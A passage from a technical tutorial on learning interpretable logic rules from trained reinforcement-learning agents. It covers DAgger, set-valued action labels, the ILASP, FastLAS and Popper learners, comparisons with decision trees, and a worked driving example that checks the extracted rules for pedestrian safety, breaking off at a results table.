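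Examples with only exclusions are useful when a separate task learns the rules for each kind of action. The 2023 study split the learning this way to make the search faster. A task that can learn only move_slow rules cannot derive move_fast(down), so it could never satisfy an example that required that action. A step in which the car moved fast can therefore serve only as a counterexample in that task.

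### States the agent never visits

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of a good driver contain few steps near the edge. If rules learned from these recordings make a small steering error, the car may drift to the edge, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too because the rules were learned from few examples there.

A rule set's errors can build up quickly. Suppose it errs in 1% of the states along the agent's usual path, and after its first error it gets every later step wrong. Over 50 steps it makes about 11 mistakes on average, and over 100 steps about 37. If the errors didn't affect later states, the averages would be 0.5 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the run.

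Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to rules, it works as follows:

1. Record the agent's own runs and learn a first rule set from them.
2. Run the rules in the environment and record the states they reach.
3. Query the agent for its action in each of these states, and use its answers as the labels, whatever the rules did there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and learn a new rule set from the whole collection.
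5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the rule set that does best in validation.

Early rule sets can lead to states that later ones will never reach. To limit this, the program can let the agent choose some of the actions during data collection and reduce the agent's share each round. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the learned policy chooses every action after the first round, often works best.

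They also prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies will do nearly as well in the states it reaches itself as the best single policy does on all the collected data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of a run. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, and a search that counts wrong actions and prefers short rules doesn't have one, so the case for using DAgger with rule sets is mostly empirical. DAgger also helps little when a single wrong action ruins the run, however much data is collected, because even the agent couldn't recover and knowing what it would do next is of little use.

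DAgger needs more than a log file. It requires running the rules, normally in a simulator, and querying the agent in whatever states come up. An agent with memory must receive every observation of the run while the rules choose the actions, because its output depends on what came before. In states far from anything in its training, the agent's action may be close to arbitrary, and the rules will still reproduce it.

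### One pass compared with DAgger

Garrido-Merchán compared DAgger with learning in one pass from the agent's runs alone, using three control tasks. The rules were ordered clauses over thresholds, with 2 to 12 bins per feature. The comparison used fifteen trained agents each for CartPole and Acrobot and five for LunarLander. Each rule set ran for 300 episodes from the same starting conditions as the agent. The returns below are averages over the middle half of the agents.

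| Task | Original agent | One pass | DAgger, 2 bins | DAgger, 12 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 221 | −467 to −240 | −201 | 155 |
| CartPole | 489.8 | below DAgger at every setting | about 210 | 479.6 |
| Acrobot | −84.3 | nearly the same as DAgger | −87.2 | −84.7 |

On LunarLander, the one-pass rules crashed the craft at every setting, even though their agreement with the agent rose steadily with the number of bins. The agreement test used states from the agent's own flights, where the craft was descending properly, and the crashes began in states outside that set. With DAgger, the average return became positive at six bins and kept rising with more bins, but it never reached the agent's.

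The three tasks differ in how easily the agent can recover from a mistake. In Acrobot, the next swing can make up for a badly timed push of the arm, with only a little time lost, so the extra data made hardly any difference. A lander that tips over near the ground has no time to recover. In CartPole, small errors add up over several hundred steps of balancing, and DAgger helped at every setting, clearly from four bins upward.

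More data can't make up for coarse predicates, however. With two bins, the CartPole rules consisted of nine clauses that pushed the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning, much as a textbook would recommend. They agreed with the agent in about 90% of held-out states, but their return was only about 210 and they almost never solved the task, even with DAgger. Three bins and about 34 clauses brought the return to 473.3. Adding bins didn't always help, though. The return dipped at four bins on CartPole and at three on Acrobot, apparently because the thresholds happened to be poorly placed around the boundary between actions, so it is worth trying several numbers of bins before choosing one.

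DAgger has a drawback for explanation that the returns don't measure. It adds states that the agent never visits in practice, and the learner may learn clauses to cover them. A reader could then mistake a clause about recovering from a steep tilt for part of the agent's normal behaviour, when it describes only how the agent would respond to another policy's mistake. Recording where each example came from makes it possible to check whether each clause ever applies on the agent's own runs.

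### Several good actions in one state

A state can have more than one correct action, unlike the states discussed so far. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, going up and going right are usually equally good, and an agent's preference between them may be tiny or random. Recording only one of them makes the labels noisy. In a region of 100 such cells, random choices would label about 50 "up" and 50 "right". A rule that always chooses "right" would seem wrong about half the time, although it never makes a bad move, and the learner would add conditions to separate cells with no relevant difference.

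Choosing the first action in a fixed order solves the problem for exact ties, but not for a neural network, whose probabilities for two actions might be 0.4601 and 0.4599 in one cell and the reverse in the next.

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, proposed labelling each state with a set of actions. An action belongs to the set if its probability is at least a fraction τ of the highest one:

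$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \{a : \pi(s,a) \ge \tau \max_{a'} \pi(s,a')\}.$$

They used τ = 0.9. If the agent jumps with probability 0.46 and goes right with probability 0.43, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.414, so both actions are acceptable.

This assumes that actions with nearly equal probabilities are nearly equally good. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm, Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration, for which this roughly holds, and they warn that the probabilities from policy-gradient methods mean something different. They also suggest applying the formula directly to action values, but this fails when the values are negative. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the best action has a value of −10, the threshold is −9, so even the best action is rejected. Setting the threshold a fixed margin below the best value would avoid this.

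ILASP can also handle sets of acceptable actions, although its inclusions are a list of atoms that must all appear. The trick is to put rules in the context. For a cell where up and right are both fine, an example could be:

```
#pos({ok}, {down, left}, {
  x(3). y(5).
  ok :- up.
  ok :- right.
}).
```

A rule set covers this example if it derives up, right or both, and neither of the other two actions. Since the rules may derive both, anyone who runs them still needs a way to choose one.

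### The 2021 method and its later record

Coppens and colleagues built their learner on CN2, a rule learner from 1989. CN2 isn't an ILP system, since its conditions compare single features with constants and have no variables that range over objects. It searches for one good rule, sets aside the examples that the rule covers, and searches again. The standard score for a candidate rule multiplies the share of examples it covers by its gain in accuracy over the whole set. That score finds the number of examples by adding up positives and negatives, which can go wrong when a state has several labels. The adapted score counts distinct examples instead:

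$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{p}{n} - \frac{P}{N}\right).$$

N is the number of examples, and P is the number of examples whose set contains the rule's action. Lowercase n and p are the same counts among the examples that the rule covers.

In an invented example with 100 states, 60 allow both up and right, 20 allow only up and 20 allow only right. A rule for going right covers 40 of the states that allow both and 10 that allow only right, so its score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1. If each state were instead labelled with just one of its allowed actions, chosen at random, about 30 of the rule's 50 states and about 50 of all 100 would have the label "right". The score would then fall to 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.05.

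The paper illustrates the effect on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and some mud near the middle. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and entering a muddy cell carries a penalty of 10. Standard CN2, with a random choice among the best actions, divided the grid into several sectors with separate rules. The set-valued version needed two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. An agent following these rules walks through the mud if it lies in the way.

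The rules may also describe a different route from the one the agent usually takes. An agent that consistently went up first would get the same two rules if it rated the two actions as nearly equal, because going right is in the set in every relevant state. Set-valued labels thus remove distinctions between actions that make almost no difference to the return. This helps a reader who wants to know how the task can be solved, but is less useful to one who wants to predict the agent's next move.

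A refinement step handles the mud. The agent plays an episode, and at each step the program records which rule applies and the action it prescribes. If the agent takes a different action, the program adds the state and the agent's action to a new training set for that rule. It then adds some examples that the rule got right, for balance, and searches for more specific rules starting from the old one. On the grid, refinement replaced the first rule with six, including a few for moving up or down beside the mud, and restored optimal performance. A reader can still start with the two general rules and treat the refinements as details.

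The larger test was a modified level of the Mario AI benchmark, where red coins give a reward and green and blue coins give a penalty. The agent sees a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario. Each square has 24 possible contents, so there are 2,400 inputs of 0 or 1. The agent can press one of five buttons or none, which gives it six actions. The learner produced ten ordered rules from 50 recorded episodes, using only the squares ahead of and above Mario. Under one rule, Mario goes right when there is a brick in one particular square and a red coin in another. The list did badly when the researchers ran it, because seven of the ten rules make Mario jump and he must go right to finish the level.

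The refined rules scored about as well as the agent over 50 episodes, but they were harder to read. The only one the paper prints has seven conditions, including that a certain square holds no red coin, blue coin or impassable border. The scores also come from only one agent on one level.

Coppens and colleagues describe the refinement as driven by how the rules perform in the environment, but in the procedure they list, the agent plays the episode and the rules only make predictions alongside it. The new examples therefore still come from states the agent visits, unlike those in DAgger, and any mistakes the rules would make after leaving the agent's path would go uncorrected. The Mario results suggest that this didn't matter much on that level, though the LunarLander results suggest that it could matter a great deal elsewhere.

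In 2026, Garrido-Merchán included a version of the 2021 method in the comparison on CartPole and Acrobot, using DAgger data for all methods. Averaged over all numbers of bins, it scored 59.0 points below the ordered clauses on CartPole and 62.6 below on Acrobot. The ordered clauses scored lower than ordinary decision trees, by more than 75 points on CartPole and about 15 on Acrobot. Garrido-Merchán calls the rebuilt method "faithful in spirit rather than in code". It takes a majority vote among all the rules that apply, whereas Coppens and colleagues read their list from top to bottom. The description of the rebuilt method also doesn't mention the refinement step. The comparison is therefore evidence against voting rule sets on these two tasks, but it doesn't show much about whether labelling states with sets of actions was a good idea.

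## Searching for a short rule set that fits the examples

Once the recorded steps have been turned into examples, a learner has to find rules that reproduce the agent's actions. Even a small vocabulary allows thousands or millions of rules. The result depends on which rules the user permits and how the learner balances a shorter rule set against a closer fit to the examples.

### How many rules are possible

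In ILASP, the user defines the permitted rules with mode declarations. A #modeh line names an atom that may serve as a head, and a #modeb line names a condition that may appear in a body. For the junction task, a small set might be:

```
#modeh(slower).
#modeb(obs_is_crossing(var(id))).
#modeb(obs_is_close(var(id), var(dist))).
#modeb(var(dist) <= const(dist)).
#constant(dist, 10).
#constant(dist, 20).
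#maxv(2).
```

The placeholder var(id) stands for a variable that ranges over vehicles, and const(dist) stands for one of the listed distances. The last line allows two variables per rule. Users normally also cap the number of conditions in a rule's body. With these declarations, ILASP could learn a rule for slowing down when a crossing vehicle is within 20 units, but it couldn't learn one with a threshold of 35, because 35 isn't a listed constant.

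*An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) notes that ILASP automatically permits the negated form of every body condition, while its sister system FastLAS permits "not" only where the user declares it. A FastLAS user who forgets to declare it won't get rules with exceptions.

Suppose all rules have the same head, there are N possible conditions, and a body may contain up to m of them. The number of possible rules R, and the number of rule sets S with up to n rules, are

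$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\binom{N}{i}, \qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{R}{k}.$$

This is a special case of a formula that Cropper and Morel (2020) prove in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. In general, a predicate with *a* arguments contributes *v^a* possible conditions if a rule may use *v* variables, so allowing more variables can greatly enlarge the search.

The table applies the formula to all six predicates of the junction task, without negation but with both "at most" and "at least" comparisons.

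| Variables | Distance constants | N | Rules with up to 3 conditions | Rules with up to 4 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, one distance | 0, 10, … 100 | 28 | 3,682 | 24,157 |
| Two vehicles, two distances | 0, 10, … 100 | 59 | 34,279 | 489,405 |
| One vehicle, one distance | 0, 1, … 100 | 208 | 1,499,992 | about 77 million |

Even the smallest entry, 3,682 rules, allows about 8.3 billion sets of up to three rules. Many of the rules are useless, such as those that require a distance to be both below 20 and above 50, and a learner can discard some of them early. But the number of rule sets grows so steeply that the search is often possible only if the distances are rounded to tens.

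### One learning task per action

With three actions and 3,682 possible rule bodies for each, a joint task has 11,046 candidate rules and 2^11,046 subsets of them. With one task per action, each task has 2^3,682 subsets, which is far fewer, though still an enormous number. Borys and Stepanova split their tower-building problem for this reason, warning that a single task would quickly make the search space very large.

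If every example must be covered and the rules for one action don't mention the others, the shortest rule set can be found by searching for the shortest rules for each action separately. This works because each action's rules affect only whether that action is derived.

This no longer holds when the learner may leave examples uncovered. If the agent slowed down but the rules derive *idle*, a joint task adds one penalty for the example. Separate tasks add two, because *slower* is missing in one and *idle* is wrong in the other. Each task may then add conditions to fit a step that the other already leaves uncovered.

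Separate tasks also rule out some short and natural rules, such as this one:

```
idle :- not slower, not faster.
```

A rule that selects idle when neither slower nor faster applies describes an agent that holds its speed unless it has a reason to change it. Such a rule could suit an action that the agent takes in very varied situations. A system learning only idle can't find this rule unless its background knowledge already includes the rules for slower and faster. Learning the actions in stages, as Borys and Stepanova did with their towers, would supply those rules, but any errors in them would carry over to the rule for idle.

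### ILASP and the price of an uncovered example

Law and colleagues describe ILASP as a series of algorithms, each of which removes a bottleneck in the one before. ILASP2i introduced the idea of working with a few relevant examples:

1. Start with an empty rule set.
2. Search all the examples for one that the current rules don't cover.
3. Add it to the relevant examples, and find the shortest rule set that covers all of these.
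4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no example is left uncovered.

The six-step run with two rocks shows how few examples this can take. Suppose the task is only to learn when the agent samples, with sample(R) as the head and dist(R,0) and sampled(R), negated or not, as the possible conditions. The empty rule set fails at step 3, where the agent samples rock 1. The shortest rule that covers this step is "sample R if dist(R,0)". That rule fails at step 4, where the agent is still on rock 1 but has already sampled it. The shortest rule that covers both steps adds the condition "not sampled(R)", and it also covers the other four steps. The result is optimal because no rule set that covers all six steps can be shorter than the shortest one for these two. On tasks with hundreds of examples, ILASP2i could be more than a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

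For noisy data, each example e has a penalty p_e, and ILASP minimises

$$|H| + \sum_{e\ \text{uncovered}} p_e,$$

where |H| is the number of literals in the rules, heads included. The sampling rule has length 3.

Relevant examples help less here, because accepting the penalty for one uncovered example often raises a rule set's score less than changing the rules would. The search may have to collect many examples of the same kind before a change is worthwhile. ILASP3 avoids this by translating an uncovered example into conditions on the rule set, for instance that it must contain at least one of certain rules and none of certain others. It then checks which other examples would also be uncovered if the rule set broke these conditions, and adds up their penalties. This gives an estimate of every rule set's score that is never too high. If the rule set with the lowest estimate actually has that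 score, it must be optimal. ILASP4 uses weaker conditions that are quicker to compute, but it needs more rounds. It was still in development in 2020, and D'Asaro's tutorial now uses it.

The penalty can decide what the explanation is. Suppose a learner is looking for the rules for slowing down at the junction and finds this one, of length 2:

```
slower :- obs_front(Id).
```

It leaves two recorded steps uncovered. In both, the agent slowed down in the middle of the junction while another vehicle was crossing. A second rule, of length 3, covers them:

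```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(Id), ego_is_crossing.
```

| Rule set | Length | Uncovered examples | Cost at penalty 1 | Cost at penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both rules | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At penalty 1, ILASP returns only the first rule, and a reader would conclude that the agent brakes only for vehicles ahead. At penalty 2, it returns both rules, and the agent appears to brake for crossing traffic too, even though the agent and the recording are the same. ILASP's output changes at a penalty of 1.5.

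In general, an extra rule is worth adding only if the examples it newly covers have a total penalty greater than its length. With a penalty of 10, a single odd step can justify a rule with nine literals. Low penalties therefore leave rare behaviour out of the explanation, while high ones add rules for accidental behaviour. It makes sense to learn the rules at several penalties and see which ones remain, and to read the list of uncovered examples, which may include the only emergency stop in the recording. If identical steps have been merged into one example with a count, the penalty should be multiplied by that count, because otherwise 500 identical steps carry the same penalty as one.

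Even at a fixed penalty, the best rule set may not be unique. In an example by D'Asaro, an access system accepts a manager with high clearance and rejects a staff member with low clearance. "Accept managers" and "accept people with high clearance" are equally short and fit equally well. FastLAS returned the manager rule, but switched to the clearance rule when D'Asaro added a one-point penalty for conditions on a person's role. Anyone extracting rules from an agent should check for such ties, because the learner returns only one of the candidates.

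### When there are too many rules to list

Every version of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe starts by listing every candidate rule, and none copes well when there are very many. For the junction task with distances in single units, ILASP would have to list 1.5 million. FastLAS instead uses the examples to build a small subset of the possible rules that is guaranteed to contain at least one optimal solution. In one of D'Asaro's toy tasks, ILASP listed ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given a single example, kept one.

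D'Asaro's guide to FastLAS 2.2.0 describes the system as built for tens of thousands of examples. FastLAS handles noise with the same penalties as ILASP. Recent applications include *LearnAD* (2026), which classifies brain networks in Alzheimer's disease, and *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026). FastLAS is less general than ILASP, which can also learn recursive rules and preferences, but rules that map features to actions rarely need either.

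FastLAS users must choose between two algorithms, --opl and --nopl. The faster one, --opl, assumes that each example has a single answer set and mentions the predicate to be learned. Ordinary recorded steps meet both conditions. The encoding with the extra atom "ok", which accepts any of several good actions, does not meet the second, so it should need --nopl. Users must also supply a scoring function, because without one every rule has a penalty of zero and FastLAS does not favor short rule sets over long ones.

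FastLAS can also find numeric thresholds by itself. D'Asaro gave it two accepted cars with speeds of 60 and 80 and two rejected ones with speeds of 30 and 110. It learned to accept speeds from 60 to 80. These bounds are the outermost accepted values, and any lower bound above 30 and up to 60 would also fit the examples. If the examples came from an agent, "speed at least 60" would be a poor guide to where its behaviour changes. Recording more steps at speeds between 30 and 60 would narrow the range of possible thresholds. By default, a rule may bound only one numeric quantity, so a rule about both speed and distance requires changing the settings.

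### Growing an ordered list

Adding one clause at a time takes much less computation but doesn't guarantee the shortest rule set. This approach goes back to FOIL, a system that Ross Quinlan published in 1990, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* uses a version of it. An invented recording of 100 steps at the junction shows how the approach works. The recording has two atoms. "Near" means that some vehicle is within 20 units, and "crossing" means that some vehicle is crossing.

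| near | crossing | Action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | slower | 20 |
| yes | no | slower | 30 |
| no | yes | idle | 10 |
| no | no | faster | 40 |

The learner scores each possible clause by multiplying its coverage by its precision. Coverage can be defined as the share of the action's remaining steps that the clause matches, and precision as the share of the clause's matching steps in which the agent took that action. "Slower if crossing" matches 30 steps, including 20 of the 50 slower steps, so it scores 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27. "Faster if not near" scores 1 × 0.8, or 0.8. "Slower if near" matches all the slower steps and no others, so it scores 1 and becomes the first clause.

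The learner then removes the 50 steps that this clause matches. Among the other 50, "idle if crossing" scores 1 and becomes the second clause. Only faster steps remain, so faster becomes the default:

```
1. slower  if near
2. idle    if crossing
3. faster  otherwise
```

If no single condition is good enough, the learner adds more to the clause, up to three in Garrido-Merchán's version. Noise causes few problems. For example, if the agent had held its speed in one of the 30 steps in the second row, the first clause would still score 0.98. The learner's weakness is that it never reconsiders a clause, so a choice that looks best at the start can leave examples that take many clauses to describe.

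### Ruling out candidates with Popper

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in 2020, searches through whole rule sets in order of size. The generate stage proposes a rule set that satisfies all the constraints so far, and the test stage runs it on the examples in Prolog. If the rule set fails, the constrain stage adds constraints that exclude related rule sets, and the loop starts again.

Suppose Popper looks for rules for slower in the same 100 steps. The 50 slower steps are positive examples and the others are negative. It might first propose:

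```
slower :- crossing.
```

This rule misses 30 positive examples, so it is too specific. Adding conditions can only make it match fewer steps, so Popper excludes every specialisation, such as "slower if crossing and near". The rule also matches the 10 idle steps, so it is too general. Adding rules can't undo these matches, so Popper excludes every generalisation, including any larger rule set that contains this rule. The next proposal, "slower if near", passes. Since Popper tries small rule sets first, the first one to pass is as short as possible.

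The constraints are about the form of the rules, so Popper doesn't have to list every candidate beforehand. This lets it learn rules with many conditions, which Cropper and Morel found ILASP3 struggled to do. Two of their experiments had roughly 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules. The 2020 version can't learn rules that contain "not", so a rule such as "idle if crossing and not near" needs a separate predicate for "no vehicle is near".

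The original Popper does not tolerate noise. If the agent held its speed in one of the 30 steps in the second row, "slower if near" would match a negative example, and Popper would reject it. No other rule over these two atoms could separate that step from the 29 like it, so the search would end without a result. ILASP would incur one penalty and keep the rule.

Later work relaxes this requirement. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts Popper to noisy data. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* describes a newer learner, MaxSynth, which minimises the sum of program size, false positives and false negatives. For a single action, this means a penalty of 1 per error, so MaxSynth would leave out the crossing-traffic rule in the penalty example.

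Scaling is still difficult. In May 2026, Borys and Stepanova warned that Popper may not find a solution in reasonable time, or at all, when the background knowledge is extensive or the permitted rules are too varied. Learning their own three predicates took a few seconds. They needed 243 examples on average to learn all three correctly, but only 77 when they picked the examples by hand, because a good counterexample excludes many wrong rules, while a random one may exclude none of those remaining.

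Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, applied Popper to motorway driving. They divided the surroundings of a car into eight sectors and described whether each was occupied and whether the vehicle there was faster or slower. They then ran ten separate tasks, with 25 to 43 possible conditions and about 1,024 labelled states each. One task produced two rules for when moving into the right lane is dangerous:

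```
rlc_isDangerous :- backRight_isBusy, backRightVel_isBigger.
rlc_isDangerous :- frontRight_isBusy, frontRightVel_isLower.
```

All ten results fitted their examples perfectly. Learning took between 0.3 and 4.1 seconds, longest for a rule with five conditions. Sharifi and Fallah constructed the states rather than recording drivers, and labelled them from their own knowledge of driving. The labels therefore contained no noise, and Popper largely recovered rules that Sharifi and Fallah already had in mind. The study is good evidence that Popper can search a space of this size quickly. It is little evidence of how well Popper learns from recordings of a trained agent, and they name noise as a weakness.

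The ten rules also don't choose an action by themselves. Sharifi and Fallah wrote another program that discards unsafe and dangerous lane changes, then picks the best remaining option.

### Reading ordered and unordered rules

ILASP, FastLAS and Popper return unordered rules, each of which holds regardless of the others. For the 100 steps at the junction, an unordered rule set would be:

```
slower :- near.
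idle   :- crossing, not near.
faster :- not near, not crossing.
```

It has eight literals, while the ordered list has five. The list is shorter because its second clause applies only when the first fails, so it can leave out "not near". A reader who sees only "idle if crossing" would expect the agent to hold its speed whenever a vehicle is crossing, but the agent slowed down in 20 of those 30 steps.

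The published lists contain harder cases. One of Garrido-Merchán's programs for the two-room key-and-door task includes the clause "pick up if not next to the door". The clause is absurd by itself, but it applies only when five earlier clauses have failed, including the ones for walking to the goal and to the key. The same program ends with two default clauses, "up" and "right", and "right" can never apply because "up" always does. In a list for the DoorKey task, "toggle the door when facing it and carrying the key" comes directly before "toggle the door when facing it". Deleting the first clause would not change which actions the list produces, but a reader might take it as a sign that the agent checks for the key. Counting how often each clause applies on the agent's own runs would reveal clauses that never apply, and comparing neighbouring clauses would reveal redundant ones.

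Unordered rules are easier to read one at a time, but they can derive several actions or none. Suppose the recording had no steps in which a vehicle was near and a vehicle was crossing. The shortest rule for idle would then be "idle if crossing", and in a state with both atoms the rules would derive both slower and idle, which no training example would contradict. An ordered list would return slower, but only because that clause happened to come first. The list always gives exactly one action, so it can be run without further decisions, but its output doesn't show that the recording contained no evidence about this state. The same is true when the default clause supplies an action because no other clause matches.

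A clause with a variable in its head can also allow more than one action. For example, "move in direction D if D leads to the key" may hold for two values of D. Prolog takes the first one it finds, while an answer set would contain both moves.

### Ordered lists compared with decision trees

A decision tree also gives exactly one action in every state, and the path to a leaf contains all the conditions for that action, so readers don't have to remember earlier clauses. Garrido-Merchán compared ordered lists with two kinds of tree and with voting rules on CartPole and Acrobot, using fifteen trained agents per task. The table gives the list's return minus the alternative's, with 95% intervals. For scale, the original agents scored about 490 on CartPole and −84 on Acrobot.

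| Alternative | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| CART tree | −78.5 (−90.6 to −66.0) | −15.0 (−28.2 to −11.7) |
| VIPER tree | −76.2 (−88.2 to −64.3) | −14.0 (−27.6 to −10.5) |
| Voting rules | +59.0 (+39.4 to +79.1) | +62.6 (+30.9 to +99.3) |

On Acrobot, the list did worse than both trees for all fifteen agents, and the intervals exclude zero. The paper describes this result as a match, but it is better described as a small, consistent loss. The original VIPER weights states by differences in action value, which these agents don't provide, so Garrido-Merchán used the gap between the network's two highest action scores instead. The voting rules are a loose reconstruction of the set-valued method of Coppens and colleagues.

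The CartPole figures understate how well a carefully tuned list performs, because they average over all the numbers of bins, including the two-bin lists that almost never solved the task. The 12-bin lists came within about 20 points of CartPole's maximum of 500, so no tree could beat them by more than that, but each has about 120 clauses, which is a lot to read.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the deficit to the list format itself, arguing that a list can't share conditions between clauses as a tree shares its upper branches. Sharing makes a tree more compact but doesn't let it represent any more policies, since writing one clause for each leaf turns any tree into an ordered list that makes the same choices. The search is at least as likely a cause, since it was greedy and limited each clause to three added conditions, while isolating one cell of the CartPole grid can take eight. Thresholds may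 also matter, because the trees chose their own while the lists used fixed bins. When Garrido-Merchán gave the lists thresholds of the kind a tree would choose, the return fell by 47.6 points on CartPole but rose by 19.0 on Acrobot, more than the lists' entire deficit there. The two Acrobot figures use different kinds of average, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that thresholds play no part.

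For a task with a few numeric features and no objects, a decision tree is the better first choice. It is quick to train, scored higher in this comparison, and doesn't need thresholds fixed in advance. Trees can also work well with relational features, as they did when the DoorKey grid changed size.

Rules with variables have an advantage over ordinary trees when the number of objects varies. "Slow down if any crossing vehicle is within 35 units" is one rule that works for any number of vehicles. An ordinary tree would need separate columns for each of the fourteen other vehicles, or a hand-made feature for the nearest crossing one. TILDE, a 1998 system included in Cropper and Dumančić's survey, combines the two approaches by learning trees whose tests are logical conditions with variables.

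Someone who wants rules can also learn a tree from the same atoms as a check. If the tree matches the agent in 95% of held-out steps and the rules match it in only 70%, the atoms contain enough information, and the problem lies in the permitted rules, the penalties or the search. If both are near 70%, the atoms are the first thing to examine.

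## A worked case: a driving agent trained to put pedestrians first

Veronese and colleagues' 2023 driving study is small enough to check by hand, from the agent's reward to the driving results of the extracted rules. The study aimed to make an agent's ethical behaviour transparent, so it also tests whether extracted rules can show which values an agent follows.

### Three values in one reward

The car and its values come from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023). The car has to cross a small grid to its destination while two pedestrians walk along the street and over the crosswalks, choosing at random where to cross. There are three separate rewards:

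- Achievement: 14 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step
- Comfort: −10 for driving over a bumpy area
- Safety: −10 for hitting a pedestrian

Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last. The ranking is strict, so no gain in comfort or speed can make up for a loss in safety. Veronese and colleagues describe the second value as passengers' safety rather than comfort, and their car avoids obstacles instead of bumps.

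Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed weights that make the best policy under the ranking also the best under a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{achievement}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{comfort}} + 0.55\,R_{\text{safety}}.$$

A policy that optimizes only for arriving quickly scores 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety, which adds up to about −9.1. The best policy under the ranking scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety, for a total of 6. It takes about four more steps but hits nothing.

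The weights alone don't rank pedestrians first, since hitting a bump subtracts 7.5 points from the sum and hitting a pedestrian only 5.5. They still work because on this map the car can avoid both with little delay. If avoiding a pedestrian took a detour of six steps, an agent maximising the same sum would score higher by hitting the pedestrian. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any finite task of this kind, but a new map may need new ones.

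### The three learned rules

For the 4,000 examples drawn from the agent's roughly 36,000 runs, ILASP had about 300 candidate rules to choose from, with up to six conditions and four variables each. Learning took about 5 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 3 hours to train the agent. The result was three rules that covered about 70% of the examples:

```
move_fast(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir,Goal), ped_pos(Dir,Ped), Goal > 1, Ped > 2.
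move_slow(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir,Goal), ped_pos(Dir,Ped), Goal < 2, Ped > 0.
move_slow(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir,Goal), distance(Ped), not ped_pos(Dir,Ped), Goal > 2.
```

Dir is a direction, Goal is the distance to the goal and Ped is the distance to a pedestrian (the paper calls them V1, V2 and V3). In plain English:

1. Move fast towards the goal if it is at least two cells away and there is a pedestrian at least three cells away in the same direction.
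2. Move slowly towards the goal if it is less than two cells away and there is a pedestrian at least one cell away in the same direction.
3. Move slowly towards the goal if it is at least three cells away and, at some distance in the same direction, there is no pedestrian.

The condition on pedestrians in rule 3 is almost always true. Two pedestrians can occupy at most two distances, so on a grid with more than two there is always a free one. The researchers may have read the rule as "if there is no pedestrian in that direction", but this would need a helper predicate:

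```
ped_in(Dir)    :- ped_pos(Dir,Ped).
move_slow(Dir) :- goal_pos(Dir,Goal), not ped_in(Dir), Goal > 2.
```

Rule 1 is also odd because it applies only when a pedestrian is present. On an empty road with the goal five cells ahead, only rule 3 applies and the car drives slowly. If a pedestrian appears four cells ahead, rule 1 applies as well and the car may drive fast. A rule that put pedestrians first would more naturally allow high speed whenever nobody was within two cells.

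### Applying the rules by hand

In the four situations below, the goal and any pedestrian are straight ahead of the car, in the direction "down". The car covers one cell when moving slowly and two when moving fast, as in the original grid.

| Goal | Pedestrian | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 3 cells | Rule 1 | move_fast(down) |
| 2 cells | none | none | no action |
| 1 cell | 1 cell | Rule 2 | move_slow(down) |
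| 5 cells | 1 cell | Rule 3 | move_slow(down) |

The first situation is the step that Veronese and colleagues use to illustrate their encoding. The rules produce the same action that was recorded for the agent. The car reaches the goal in one move and stops short of the pedestrian.

In the second case, the road is clear and the goal is two cells away, but no rule applies. Rule 1 requires a pedestrian, rule 2 requires a nearer goal, and rule 3 requires a farther one. The researchers added an action called move_default, which moves the car slowly when the rules derive no other action. They included no action for stopping, although the car in the original grid could stand still and stopping is the most obvious way to protect a pedestrian.

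In the third situation, rule 2 sends the car into a pedestrian. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that this rule "may seem critical", but argue that it is dangerous only if a pedestrian stands on the goal cell, which cannot happen because only the car can enter goal cells. This fits the original grid, where pedestrians keep to the street and the crosswalks. The argument also depends on a slow move taking the car exactly one cell, into a goal directly in front of it. On a real road, the rule would be unsafe because people often stand where a car is about to stop.

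The defence doesn't help in the fourth situation, where the pedestrian is on an ordinary cell one step ahead and rule 3 as written moves the car into that cell. With the helper predicate, rule 3 would not apply and the car would take the default action, but that action also moves the car, and the paper doesn't say in which direction.

Rule 1 has a similar problem when two pedestrians are ahead. If one is a single cell away and the other is three cells away, the second satisfies the rule's condition, so the rule permits a fast move despite the first. Rules 1 and 3 can also apply together and derive both a fast and a slow move. The study doesn't explain how the rule agent chose between them.

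None of the rules includes a condition on obstacles, even though the feature map supplied their positions, so putting an obstacle directly ahead of the car would not change any result in the table. Every rule also moves the car towards the goal, so the rules never produce a detour.

### The driving record

Veronese and colleagues ran the rules as an agent in 1,000 random scenarios and compared it with the original agent. The collision figures are averages per run, with standard deviations. The percentages refer to the default action.

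| | Original agent | Rule agent |
|---|---|---|
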